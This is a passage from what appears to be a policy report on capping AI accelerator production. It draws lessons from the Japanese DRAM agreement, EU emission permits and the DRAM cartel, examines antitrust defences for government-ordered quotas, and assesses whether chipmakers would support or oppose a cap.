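The agreement may have taught Japanese companies to restrain output without being told to by the government. In 1981 three of them had announced that they would stop increasing production, but the freeze failed when Oki and Mitsubishi announced increases. In 1989, after MITI had withdrawn most of its direct controls, demand weakened and the large producers cut output one after another. Prices stayed above the American minimums for months, although factories had spare capacity.

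Flamm interviewed Japanese chip executives at the time. When he asked one executive why his company didn't cut prices to sell more, the executive pointed through the window at a rival's headquarters and said the rival would cut prices too. Another source described unofficial meetings where managers had printouts of every company's output and capacity. Flamm considers this evidence anecdotal because data on profit margins weren't available.

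Quotas on accelerators would require regulators to collect the same information. The market is also more concentrated today. On the concentration index used earlier, Flamm's figures for DRAM tended towards 1,000 when a chip reached mass production, while the figure for high-bandwidth memory is 4,174. The makers of that memory should find it easier to learn to limit output than the Japanese companies did.

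#### How the gain eroded

The agreement did not restrict South Korean companies. Higher prices sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, according to Irwin. By 1992, Micron was accusing them of dumping too. Samsung became the world's largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s. Hyundai's chip business later absorbed Goldstar's and became SK Hynix. Japan's last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it.

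The 1986 agreement did not restrain any of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory today. It was only one cause of Japan's decline, since Korean companies also invested heavily during slumps and made cheaper chips for personal computers. But the agreement let the Korean companies sell at high prices when they were new to the business and had the most to learn.

Customers also organised against the agreement. In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby group for computer makers to get the minimum prices removed. American trade officials told chipmakers and computer makers to settle their differences, and the renewed agreement of 1991 dropped the minimum prices. Computer makers needed about two years to organise because they had not expected the agreement to raise their costs so much. Today's cloud companies are fewer and richer, so they would probably organise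 against a chip cap before it became law.

### Free emission permits in Europe

The European Union's emissions trading system, which started in 2005, caps the carbon dioxide that power stations and factories emit. Companies need a permit for each tonne, and governments at first gave almost all the permits away. Companies that received free permits could still charge customers for the permits' value.

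Suppose a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide costs €20, and a coal-fired power station emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Even if the owner got the permits for free, they could be sold instead of used, so the station won't generate electricity unless the price covers the €18 per megawatt-hour in lost permit sales. If coal stations set the market price, all electricity becomes more expensive by that amount, and nuclear stations, which need no permits, collect the increase too. Owners of old accelerators would gain in much the same way under a chip cap.

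Jos Sijm and colleagues estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100 per cent of the permits' value to customers. In a 2008 study for the environmental group WWF, the research firm Point Carbon forecast that power companies in five countries would make windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion between 2008 and 2012. The range is wide mainly because the profits depended on future permit prices and on how much of that value companies would pass on.

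The first EU carbon permits lost most of their value in 2006, when emissions data showed that governments had issued too many. A chip cap set above what the industry could make would likewise create no rent. From 2013, governments required most power companies to buy their permits at auction, and so took much of the rent. Power companies had not asked for the cap, but once it was coming they had a strong reason to want free permits.

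### What an accelerator cap would have in common with them

| Case | Who held the quotas | Entry from outside | Who policed output | State's share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil | Well owners | Easy: imports | State regulator, backed by federal law | Small: production tax |
| OPEC | Member states | Slow but large: new oilfields | Nobody with power to punish | Nearly all |
| Japanese cars | Carmakers | Easy: factories in America | Japan's government | Ordinary taxes |
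| Memory chips | No formal quotas | Slow: South Korean companies | Japan's government, under American threats | Ordinary taxes |
| EU emissions | Power and industrial companies | Little: the cap covered new plants | National regulators, with fines | Little at first, then auctions |

Entering the market would be harder for accelerators than for oil or cars. A newcomer would need advanced lithography machines from ASML and years of experience running them. But the South Korean companies also entered a difficult business while prices were high. The most likely new entrant today is China, whose government is willing to pay for expansion. A cap that left China out would put Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers in the position of the Japanese companies in 1986, with high profits at first and a stronger competitor later. If China joined, the cap would be closer to the European system, which covers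 new producers as well as existing ones.

A cap on chip output would also be easier to police than OPEC's quotas. Inspectors would watch a few very large factories, whereas Texas had thousands of wells. Accelerators are valuable and easy to carry, so they would be as tempting to smuggle as memory chips were in 1986. But the smuggled memory chips had usually left the factory legally. Counting accelerators at the factory would catch overproduction even if some of them later disappeared.

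It is an open question who would hold the quotas and how much of the gains the state would take. If governments gave companies the quotas for free, as Japan did with cars, producers would keep most of the rent until new competitors or a change in the law removed it. If governments auctioned the quotas, producers would have little reason to prefer a cap to open competition. Europe moved from giving quotas away to auctioning them within eight years, so chip companies offered free quotas would have to allow for a later government charging for them.

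## Whether antitrust law would allow coordinated output limits

Companies that agree among themselves to limit output or fix prices break antitrust law in most rich countries, and in the United States their managers can go to prison. A government that gave chipmakers quotas would be ordering them to do something similar. Memory makers have particular reason to check that such an order would protect them from antitrust liability, because all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) belonged to a price-fixing cartel around 2000.

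### The memory cartel of 1998 to 2002

The main makers of DRAM chips agreed on the prices they charged large computer companies, including Dell, IBM and Apple. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006), managers discussed prices for particular customers with their competitors and then quoted the agreed prices. They also exchanged sales figures to check that nobody was cheating. BetaNews' *Samsung Guilty of Memory Price Fixing* (2005) reports that, as a result, at least two computer companies raised their prices and others put less memory in their machines.

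The Justice Department began investigating in 2002 because memory prices had risen sharply the year before, according to Out-Law News' *Chip maker faces $300 million fine for price fixing*. Micron then reported the other cartel members. Antitrust authorities often spare the first member that confesses, and Micron escaped fines in both the United States and Europe. One of its regional sales managers served six months of home detention for withholding and altering documents that a grand jury wanted.

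| Company | American fine | European fine |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $300m | €145.7m |
| Hynix (now SK Hynix) | $185m | €51.5m |
| Infineon | $160m | €56.7m |
| Elpida, NEC and Hitachi | $84m (Elpida) | €41.3m |
| Toshiba | – | €17.6m |
| Mitsubishi | – | €16.6m |
| Nanya | – | €1.8m |
| Micron | Immunity | Immunity |

The figures for the European fines come from the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010), which announced the Commission's first settlement of a cartel case. The Commission reduced the fines by 10 per cent for companies that admitted the facts, and also gave those that had helped the investigation a reduction of up to 45 per cent.

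By March 2006, US fines in the DRAM price-fixing case had passed $731 million, slightly less than a tenth of the country's DRAM sales in 2004 (own arithmetic). Eleven managers from Infineon, Hynix and Samsung had accepted prison terms of four to eight months. Clubic's *Entente présumée sur les prix de la RAM* puts the longest term in the case at fourteen months. One Samsung manager served eight months and later became president of the company's European business.

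Buyers also sued. Their lawyer, Steve Berman, said they won a $300 million settlement, according to PC Gamer's *Lawsuit alleges Samsung, Micron, and Hynix colluded to drive up DRAM prices*. A separate settlement for people who bought the chips indirectly, for example inside computers, came to about $310 million.

### Restricting output without an agreement

In 2018 Berman's firm sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron again, alleging that they had agreed in 2016 to restrict supply. Law Street Media's *Antitrust Class Action Accuses Micron, Samsung, and SK Hynix* describes a later complaint, which alleged that prices rose 350 per cent and that the companies exchanged information through research firms.

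In March 2022, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claims over 2016 to 2018. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, but they may watch one another and independently make the same choice. With only three large producers, each can see that if it expands, the others will probably follow and prices will fall. Buyers who have no direct evidence of an agreement must therefore point to additional facts, known as plus factors, that are hard to explain without one.

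In June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses sued the same three companies over the current shortage, alleging that they had restricted the supply of ordinary DRAM since late 2022 and that prices rose 697 per cent in 18 months. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the suit. She compared the alleged conduct to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026), but has not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

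LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) reports that the judge was persuaded by allegations that three memory makers failed to expand ordinary memory production despite record prices, and that all three decided within one quarter to stop making a type of memory that was still widely used. According to the complaint, all three also began asking customers nearly identical vetting questions in January 2026, which she thought strongly supported an inference of conspiracy. She did not find the shift to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) suspicious by itself, because HBM was more profitable. She gave no weight to meetings at trade conferences, and she held that the companies' public statements to investors did not help the plaintiffs.

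Under a cap, companies would routinely decline to expand despite high prices. If new chips could go only to monitored data centres, sellers would also need to ask customers similar questions. A law that required this behaviour would give each company an innocent explanation for it. The law would also make a real conspiracy harder to detect, because buyers could no longer cite the behaviour as evidence.

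Suppliers further up the chain also face antitrust scrutiny. In July 2026, South Korean prosecutors raided the local offices of Rambus, Montage and Renesas over alleged price-fixing of the small chips that link processors to memory (Hsiao, 2026, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*).

### Government orders and government encouragement

No one appears to have published an analysis of how antitrust law would apply to a cap on AI chip output, but American courts have often decided how far a government's involvement protects companies from antitrust liability.

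In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that made raisin growers hand over most of their crop to a committee, which controlled its sale to support the price. The Court held that antitrust law does not apply to a state's own policy. Under later cases, private companies can use this "state action" defence only if the state has clearly chosen to restrict competition and actively supervises how they do it.

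The defence covers policies of American states, such as California or Texas. Congress would have to exempt a national cap explicitly, because courts rarely infer exemptions.

Encouragement from officials does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. In the mid-1930s large oil companies bought up surplus petrol in the American Midwest to support prices, and later argued in court that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval did not protect them, because Congress had set out a formal way to get an exemption and the companies had not used it.

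Japan's carmakers got clearer assurances before they limited their exports in 1981. The US attorney general wrote to the Japanese government that if MITI ordered the limit, American law should treat the companies' compliance as compelled. MITI's guidance to memory chip makers after the 1986 agreement would have been a weaker defence, because it was not an order.

Competitors may also lobby together for a law such as a cap, even if they want it in order to reduce competition. This rule is named after two Supreme Court cases, *Noerr* and *Pennington*. Nvidia and AMD could therefore campaign for free quotas, and could probably propose how to divide them. But they could not start cutting output together while they waited for the law, and exchanging sales forecasts to prepare their proposal could expose them to antitrust liability.

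### Orders from foreign governments

TSMC and SK Hynix would mostly be following Taiwanese and South Korean law, so American courts would consider a different set of defences.

The most direct defence is foreign sovereign compulsion. In 1970 an American court rejected a claim against oil companies that had refused to supply a refiner, because Venezuela's government had forbidden the sales. The defence requires a real order backed by serious penalties, and the American antitrust agencies do not accept it for conduct that takes place mainly in the United States. It would cover a Taiwanese limit on wafers made in Taiwan, but not an agreement between SK Hynix and Micron on what to charge customers in California.

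The act of state doctrine stops American courts from invalidating a foreign government's official acts in its own territory. It would help companies defend against a lawsuit that challenged Taiwan's quotas themselves, but not against one that accused them of agreeing on something the quotas did not cover. Courts can also dismiss a case out of comity, or respect for another country's laws and interests, especially if a company could not obey both countries' laws at once.

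An American union, the International Association of Machinists, sued OPEC and its member states in 1978 for fixing the price of oil. The trial court ruled that the states were immune, because controlling the output of their natural resources was a government function and not a commercial activity. In 1981 the appeals court upheld the result under the act of state doctrine. Another appeals court used similar reasoning in 2011 to reject suits against oil companies, some of them owned by OPEC members.

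Host governments that set chip quotas could probably rely on the same protections, but TSMC could not claim immunity as part of the state. A company qualifies only if a foreign government owns most of its shares, and Taiwan's development fund owns about 6 per cent of TSMC. Congress could also change the rules. Members have repeatedly proposed a bill, NOPEC, that would let the US government sue oil-producing states over output limits.

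#### The vitamin C case

In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for agreeing to limit supply and raise prices. The companies admitted coordinating but said China's government had required it. China's commerce ministry told the court the same thing, in what was reportedly its first such appearance in an American case.

The buyers had evidence against this. China had told the World Trade Organization that it stopped controlling vitamin C exports in 2002, and the companies had sometimes charged more than the supposed minimum price. In 2013 a jury found that the government had not compelled them, and the court ordered two companies to pay about $147 million.

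An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2016, reasoning that it had to accept the ministry's description of Chinese law. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2018, holding that American courts should give a foreign government's account "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. The appeals court reconsidered the case and in 2021 voted two to one to dismiss it on grounds of comity, because it found that Chinese law did require the companies to fix prices and limit quantities.

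The companies won, but the case took sixteen years and the outcome depended on how judges read vague export rules. A chip company would want its government to publish an order stating exactly how much the company may produce, and to describe the order the same way to everyone.

### Europe and Asia

European Union law makes a similar distinction. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the EU's highest court held that the ban on cartels doesn't apply if a national law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete, but still applies if the law only encourages collusion or makes it easier.

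EU competition law can override even a national law that requires companies to limit output. Italy once required its match manufacturers to belong to a consortium that divided production among them. The EU court ruled in 2003 that competition authorities must disregard such a law if it conflicts with EU law. The authorities could not punish companies for having obeyed the law before they decided to disregard it, but could punish them for continuing afterwards. A Dutch or German law limiting chip output would therefore be less secure than an EU regulation.

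A foreign law that permits a cartel without requiring it does not protect the cartel's members from EU antitrust law. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American exporters pointed out that American law exempted their export association. The EU court replied that the law did not require them to form one, so they could have obeyed both American and EU law.

South Korea's competition law exempts legitimate conduct under other laws, but Korean courts read the exemption narrowly, and relying on informal guidance is risky. In 2005 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined the telephone company KT for fixing prices with a rival, although KT said it had followed guidance from the communications ministry. Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission can approve some agreements between competitors that serve the public interest. In both countries, a specific law imposing quotas would be safer than general exceptions.

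If China stayed outside the cap, its competition authority could punish companies for obeying the cap and put pressure on those with large Chinese sales. China's anti-monopoly law covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. The authority investigated Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in 2018 over memory prices and said it had found a great deal of evidence, though it announced no fines.

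### What a cap's legal text would need

The legal text would have to set each producer's quota, or say exactly how officials calculate it, and impose real penalties for exceeding it. Each government would have to enforce the limits on its own companies. A treaty alone might not protect companies in American courts, which often cannot apply a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out.

The American law granting the exemption would also have to override state competition laws. The plaintiffs in the current memory case rely on federal law and the laws of California, Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin. Federal antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so a gap in the exemption could cost a company more than it gained from the cap.

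A 1975 law is a precedent for a narrow antitrust exemption linked to an international agreement. It lets American oil companies share information and coordinate supplies under the International Energy Agency's emergency plans. Officials must monitor the companies' meetings, and the companies must keep records. They lose the exemption if they go beyond the approved plan.

An exemption for chipmakers could cover keeping output within the quota, reporting output to inspectors, and buying or selling quotas through an official exchange. It would not need to cover agreements on prices, and the cap would not require Nvidia and AMD to divide customers between them or the three memory makers to discuss which factories they will build next. All three practices would remain illegal unless governments specifically exempted them.

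The ban would still affect profits. In the earlier bargaining example with a cap on memory, the three memory companies could earn an extra 133 by negotiating together, and the ban would leave that money with the designer.

Companies could also agree to make less than the cap allows. In the worked example, three companies earn a joint profit of 1,500 under a cap of 50 accelerators, but if they secretly hold output at 40, they earn 1,600 together. Antitrust law would still forbid that agreement, but it would be hard to prove if each company could blame shortages or cautious planning for the low output.

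### How monitoring could help companies collude

Secret agreements often fail because companies cannot tell whether their partners are cheating. Inspectors who count chips would collect the information needed to detect cheating, whereas the DRAM cartel's members had to exchange sales figures themselves.

Suppose the three companies in the earlier example agree to hold total output at 40, but one doubles its own output, and the other two return to open competition once they notice. If they notice after one quarter, the cheater earns 178 more than it would have under the agreement, then 133 less in every later quarter, so it is worse off overall within two more quarters. If they take a year to notice, it first earns 711 more, and its later losses take more than five quarters to cancel that gain (own arithmetic, treating the example's profits as quarterly and ignoring interest). Frequent public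 reports on each company's output would therefore make collusion easier to sustain by exposing cheating sooner.

In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded in 1997 that the published data had probably helped companies coordinate.

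Publishing only industry totals would not fully solve the problem in such a concentrated industry. If SK Hynix knew total HBM output, it could subtract its own to find Samsung and Micron's combined output. With only two producers, each could calculate the other's output exactly. In guidance they withdrew in 2023, American antitrust agencies treated some exchanges of healthcare information as safe if the data were at least three months old and came from at least five companies, none with more than a quarter of the total. Three memory makers could not have met that test.

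The MIRI draft treaty would track each accelerator from the factory to a data centre, so its inspectors would also learn who buys from whom. This information would be particularly useful to companies that wanted to divide customers among themselves, because each could see when a rival had taken one of its own. Inspectors could keep these records confidential and publish only yearly totals after a delay. But the treaty's member governments would probably want detailed figures to check one another's compliance, and some might share them with their own chip companies.

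## Whether producers would support a cap

Only Congress could exempt chip quotas from American antitrust law, so lobbying by chip companies could decide whether a cap passes. Economists have argued for decades that industries sometimes welcome regulation, but their arguments depend on conditions that a chip cap might not meet. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

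### Why an industry might want limits

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies that each stand to gain a lot will organise, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. The AI chip market doesn't fit this pattern well, because its main buyers are some of the world's richest companies. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent $15.8 million on federal lobbying and Nvidia spent $1.9 million, according to figures in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

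Stigler also pointed out that politics changes how an industry divides its gains. When the United States limited oil imports, small refiners got larger quotas relative to their size than big ones did. Nvidia could expect politicians to favour AMD and start-ups in the same way.

In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why companies prefer quotas to taxes. The three competitors in the earlier example make 60 accelerators and earn 1,200 in total. Free quotas that cut output to 40 would raise their profit to 1,600. A tax of 26.7 per accelerator would cut output by the same amount but leave them only 533, because the government would collect the other 1,067. The companies gain only if the quotas are free, the law keeps newcomers out, and someone stops each company from exceeding its quota.

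Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick showed in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982) that even a costly rule can enrich some companies if it costs their rivals more or makes new plants harder to build. Using share prices, they found that owners of copper, lead and zinc smelters gained after a 1973 Supreme Court decision made it harder to build new smelters in places with clean air. Textile companies also seemed to gain from a federal limit on cotton dust in mills, though Hughes, Magat and Ricks disputed that result in 1986. The smelters are the better comparison because a chip cap would also restrict new capacity.

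In 1983, Bruce Yandle, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists want to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the ban because it closes the legal shops for a day. Politicians can cite the Baptists' reasons, and the two groups can support the same rule without ever meeting.

In a campaign for a chip cap, AI safety researchers could play the role of the Baptists, who supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons. Chipmakers don't fit the role of the bootleggers well, because the bootleggers profited from a ban that closed other people's businesses, while a cap would restrict the chipmakers' own output. Companies that already own many accelerators, and any chipmaker the cap left out, would be closer to the bootleggers' position.

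### What chip companies said about export limits

So far, chip companies have mostly faced limits on whom they may sell to. These limits reduce demand rather than supply, so they affect profit very differently from a cap on output. Suppose the industry can make 40 accelerators and sells them at 60 each. If an export rule shuts out a quarter of the buyers, the industry has to lower its price to 46.7 to sell all 40, and its profit falls from 1,600 to 1,067.

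The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, came closest to a system of quotas. It would have let 18 allies buy freely and capped most other countries at about 50,000 H100-class chips each. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against it (Dangor 2025, *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*). Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it an attempt to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition" (PC Gamer, *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions*). John Neuffer, who leads the Semiconductor Industry Association, said it would mean "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" (Mobile World Live, *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs*).

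AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, made a similar argument to a Senate committee that May, warning that countries without access to American chips would adopt other technology. By contrast, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the effect of the new American restrictions manageable in January. Nvidia publicly welcomed the Trump administration's decision in May to drop the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules*.

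The GAIN AI Act, proposed later in 2025, would have required companies to certify that they had no pending American orders before exporting advanced chips to China and other restricted countries. While chips were scarce, this would have amounted to a ban on those exports. Nvidia said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'* (2025).

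Some of Nvidia's customers disagreed. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly backed the bill and that Amazon had privately told Senate staff that it supported it. Under the bill, both companies would have faced less competition for Nvidia's chips. This is the kind of self-interested support that Yandle described, though here it came from buyers of the chips. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence act.

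Nvidia might resist a cap that relied on tracking every chip, even if the limit itself was profitable, but counting chips at the factory would avoid that dispute. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or back doors. The company later developed location software that customers could choose to install, so it seems to object more to compulsion than to tracking. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to report their location. A proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips was still before the Senate in November 2026, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

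The newest export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That limit equals about 760 H100s. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association doesn't appear to have commented on it publicly.

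One part of the rule may suit Nvidia and AMD. Foundries and packaging companies need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the American government recognises the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that designers based in Israel and some other places can't qualify automatically and face immediate disruption. Large American designers should have little trouble, so the rule restricts entry much as Stigler would predict. The rule also gives governments a list of designers, which they could use to allocate quotas.

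Public statements by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron on these four measures are hard to find. The three companies sell much of their high-bandwidth memory to chip designers, and the export limits affect those designers first.

### What they spend in Washington

Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying in all of 2024 but $2.15 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In August it set up a political action committee, to which each employee can give up to $5,000 a year for donations to candidates of both parties, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom* (2026). AMD raised its lobbying budget in 2025 while Intel and Qualcomm cut theirs, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

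Nvidia's latest lobbying filing covers export controls, competition policy, 6G networks and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject doesn't show what position a company took on it.

These sums are a poor guide to what Nvidia would spend lobbying for or against a cap. If a cap changed its operating profit by 1 per cent, it would gain or lose about $775 million a quarter, about 360 times its lobbying budget.

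### Calls to slow AI

Nvidia's Jensen Huang was the chip industry's most prominent opponent of the call for slower AI development that Dario Amodei of Anthropic made in September 2026. Huang told a conference that month that the industry needed no new laws or regulations, though he thought a company should stop and fix an unsafe product, according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he told CBS News the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else".

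Huang's position seems to have hardened. In August he said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but in September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). He also challenged Amodei in person, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Huang was chief executive when he made these remarks, and he resigned on 12 November.

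No other big supplier of accelerators appears to have taken as clear a position. AMD seems to have said nothing publicly about slowing AI. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta designs some chips but buys most of them, also opposed a slowdown, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*.

Huang was answering a proposal to slow the development of AI models, which would reduce demand for chips without making them scarce. Any profit-seeking chip company should oppose that. He doesn't seem to have commented publicly on a cap on chip output that came with free quotas.

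### The case that producers would support a cap

Chip companies would be most likely to support a cap if they expected governments to restrict AI anyway, because they would then compare the cap with other restrictions instead of with unrestricted growth. If a ban on large training runs removed half the buyers at every price, the three competitors in the worked example would make 30 accelerators instead of 60, and their total profit would fall from 1,200 to 600. If governments instead capped output at 30 without restricting buyers, the companies would make the same number of accelerators as under the ban, but their total profit would be 1,500.

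Europe's power companies faced a similar choice over free emission permits.

A mild cap would be easier for producers to accept. If Nvidia could expand output by only 25 per cent next year instead of 75, it would need to raise prices by 30 per cent to earn the same gross profit as it would without the cap. If the price elasticity of demand were one, prices would rise by 40 per cent. Memory makers might gain even more if they held the quotas, because a lasting limit would also protect them from another glut like the one in 2023.

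Companies that wanted a cap might not say so. A chipmaker that endorsed a safety limit would admit that its product could be dangerous, and one that talked about higher profits would embarrass the politicians proposing the cap. Public silence would therefore be weak evidence of opposition.

### The case that they would fight it

Companies' most obvious reason to oppose a cap is the growth they would lose. Nvidia expects revenue to rise by 75 per cent next year, and Su expects AMD's data-centre business to grow by well over 100 per cent by 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lisa Su Says Customers Want 'A Lot More Compute'*. If AMD's output would otherwise double, its gross margin of about 55 per cent means it would have to raise prices by 55 per cent to earn the same gross profit under a freeze. Nvidia would need a similar rise, 56 per cent, because its higher margin offsets its slower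 growth. But AMD's data-centre business includes ordinary server processors, and its accelerator sales may be growing faster than the rest. If accelerator sales would otherwise triple, AMD would need a rise of 110 per cent.

AMD would also lose its chance to catch up with Nvidia. Gairola reports in *AMD CEO Lisa Su Addresses AI Infrastructure Bottleneck Fears* that AMD has about three gigawatts of installations planned with customers through 2027. A freeze could force AMD to break some of its promises to these customers and leave Nvidia paying for components it couldn't use.

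Companies might also expect a later government to tighten the cap. Governments would already have the inspectors, records and legal powers, so a further cut would take only one more decision. In the worked example, free quotas for 40 accelerators raise total profit from 1,200 to 1,600, but a limit of 10 would reduce it to 700. Companies would expect to lose from the cap, on average, if they thought the chance of that cut was above 44 per cent.

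The state could also take the rent, as European governments did by auctioning permits and as the United States has tried to do with its charge on H200s. If governments kept the cap at 40 but replaced free quotas with the tax described earlier, the companies would earn only 533. The original deal would be unattractive to companies if they put the chance of this above about 38 per cent. If they saw a one-in-four chance of each of the two outcomes they fear, and assumed that the two wouldn't happen together, their average profit would be about 1,108, less than they earn without a cap.

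For now, producers seem more likely to oppose a cap than support it. The American government shows little sign of forcing AI companies to slow down, so chipmakers would compare a cap with rapid growth. That could change quickly if a serious accident made a ban on training look likely.

### Likely positions and what would change them

Governments could reduce producers' fear of further cuts by fixing the cap for several years, or by promising to buy back quotas whenever they tightened it, though buybacks would make it expensive to tighten the cap in response to a new danger. They could reduce producers' fear of losing the rent by writing the government's share into the law at the start.

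Some of that share could compensate the losers. In the earlier estimate, a freeze on accelerators would cost Lam Research about $1.5 billion a quarter, only 2 per cent of Nvidia's operating profit. But Nvidia would have little reason to share its gain with Lam unless the law required it.

The positions in the table are this report's inferences, not statements by the companies. They assume that governments cap finished accelerators, give designers free quotas based on recent output, include China and don't restrict demand. A "deep cut" means limiting output to replacement plus modest expansion.

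| Type of company | Slower growth | Freeze | Deep cut | What could change its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Might accept | Uncertain | Oppose | Support a freeze if the law fixes the limit for years and cancels surplus purchase commitments; oppose if it auctions quotas |
| AMD | Lean against | Oppose | Oppose | Accept slower growth if quotas follow contracted capacity |
| Google and Broadcom | Lean against | Oppose | Oppose | Accept slower growth if a later base year gives TPUs a larger share |
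| Chip start-ups | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Support if the law reserves quotas for newcomers |
| TSMC | Neutral | Lean against | Oppose | Support a freeze on wafers if foundries hold the quotas |
| SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Lean against | Oppose | Oppose | Support a freeze on memory stacks if they hold the quotas |
| Equipment makers | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Strongly oppose | Accept if compensated, or if governments ration new machines instead |
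| Materials suppliers | Neutral | Lean against | Oppose | Soften if the cap counts chips, which encourages larger ones |
| Cloud companies that mostly buy chips | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Support if they receive free permits to install chips |
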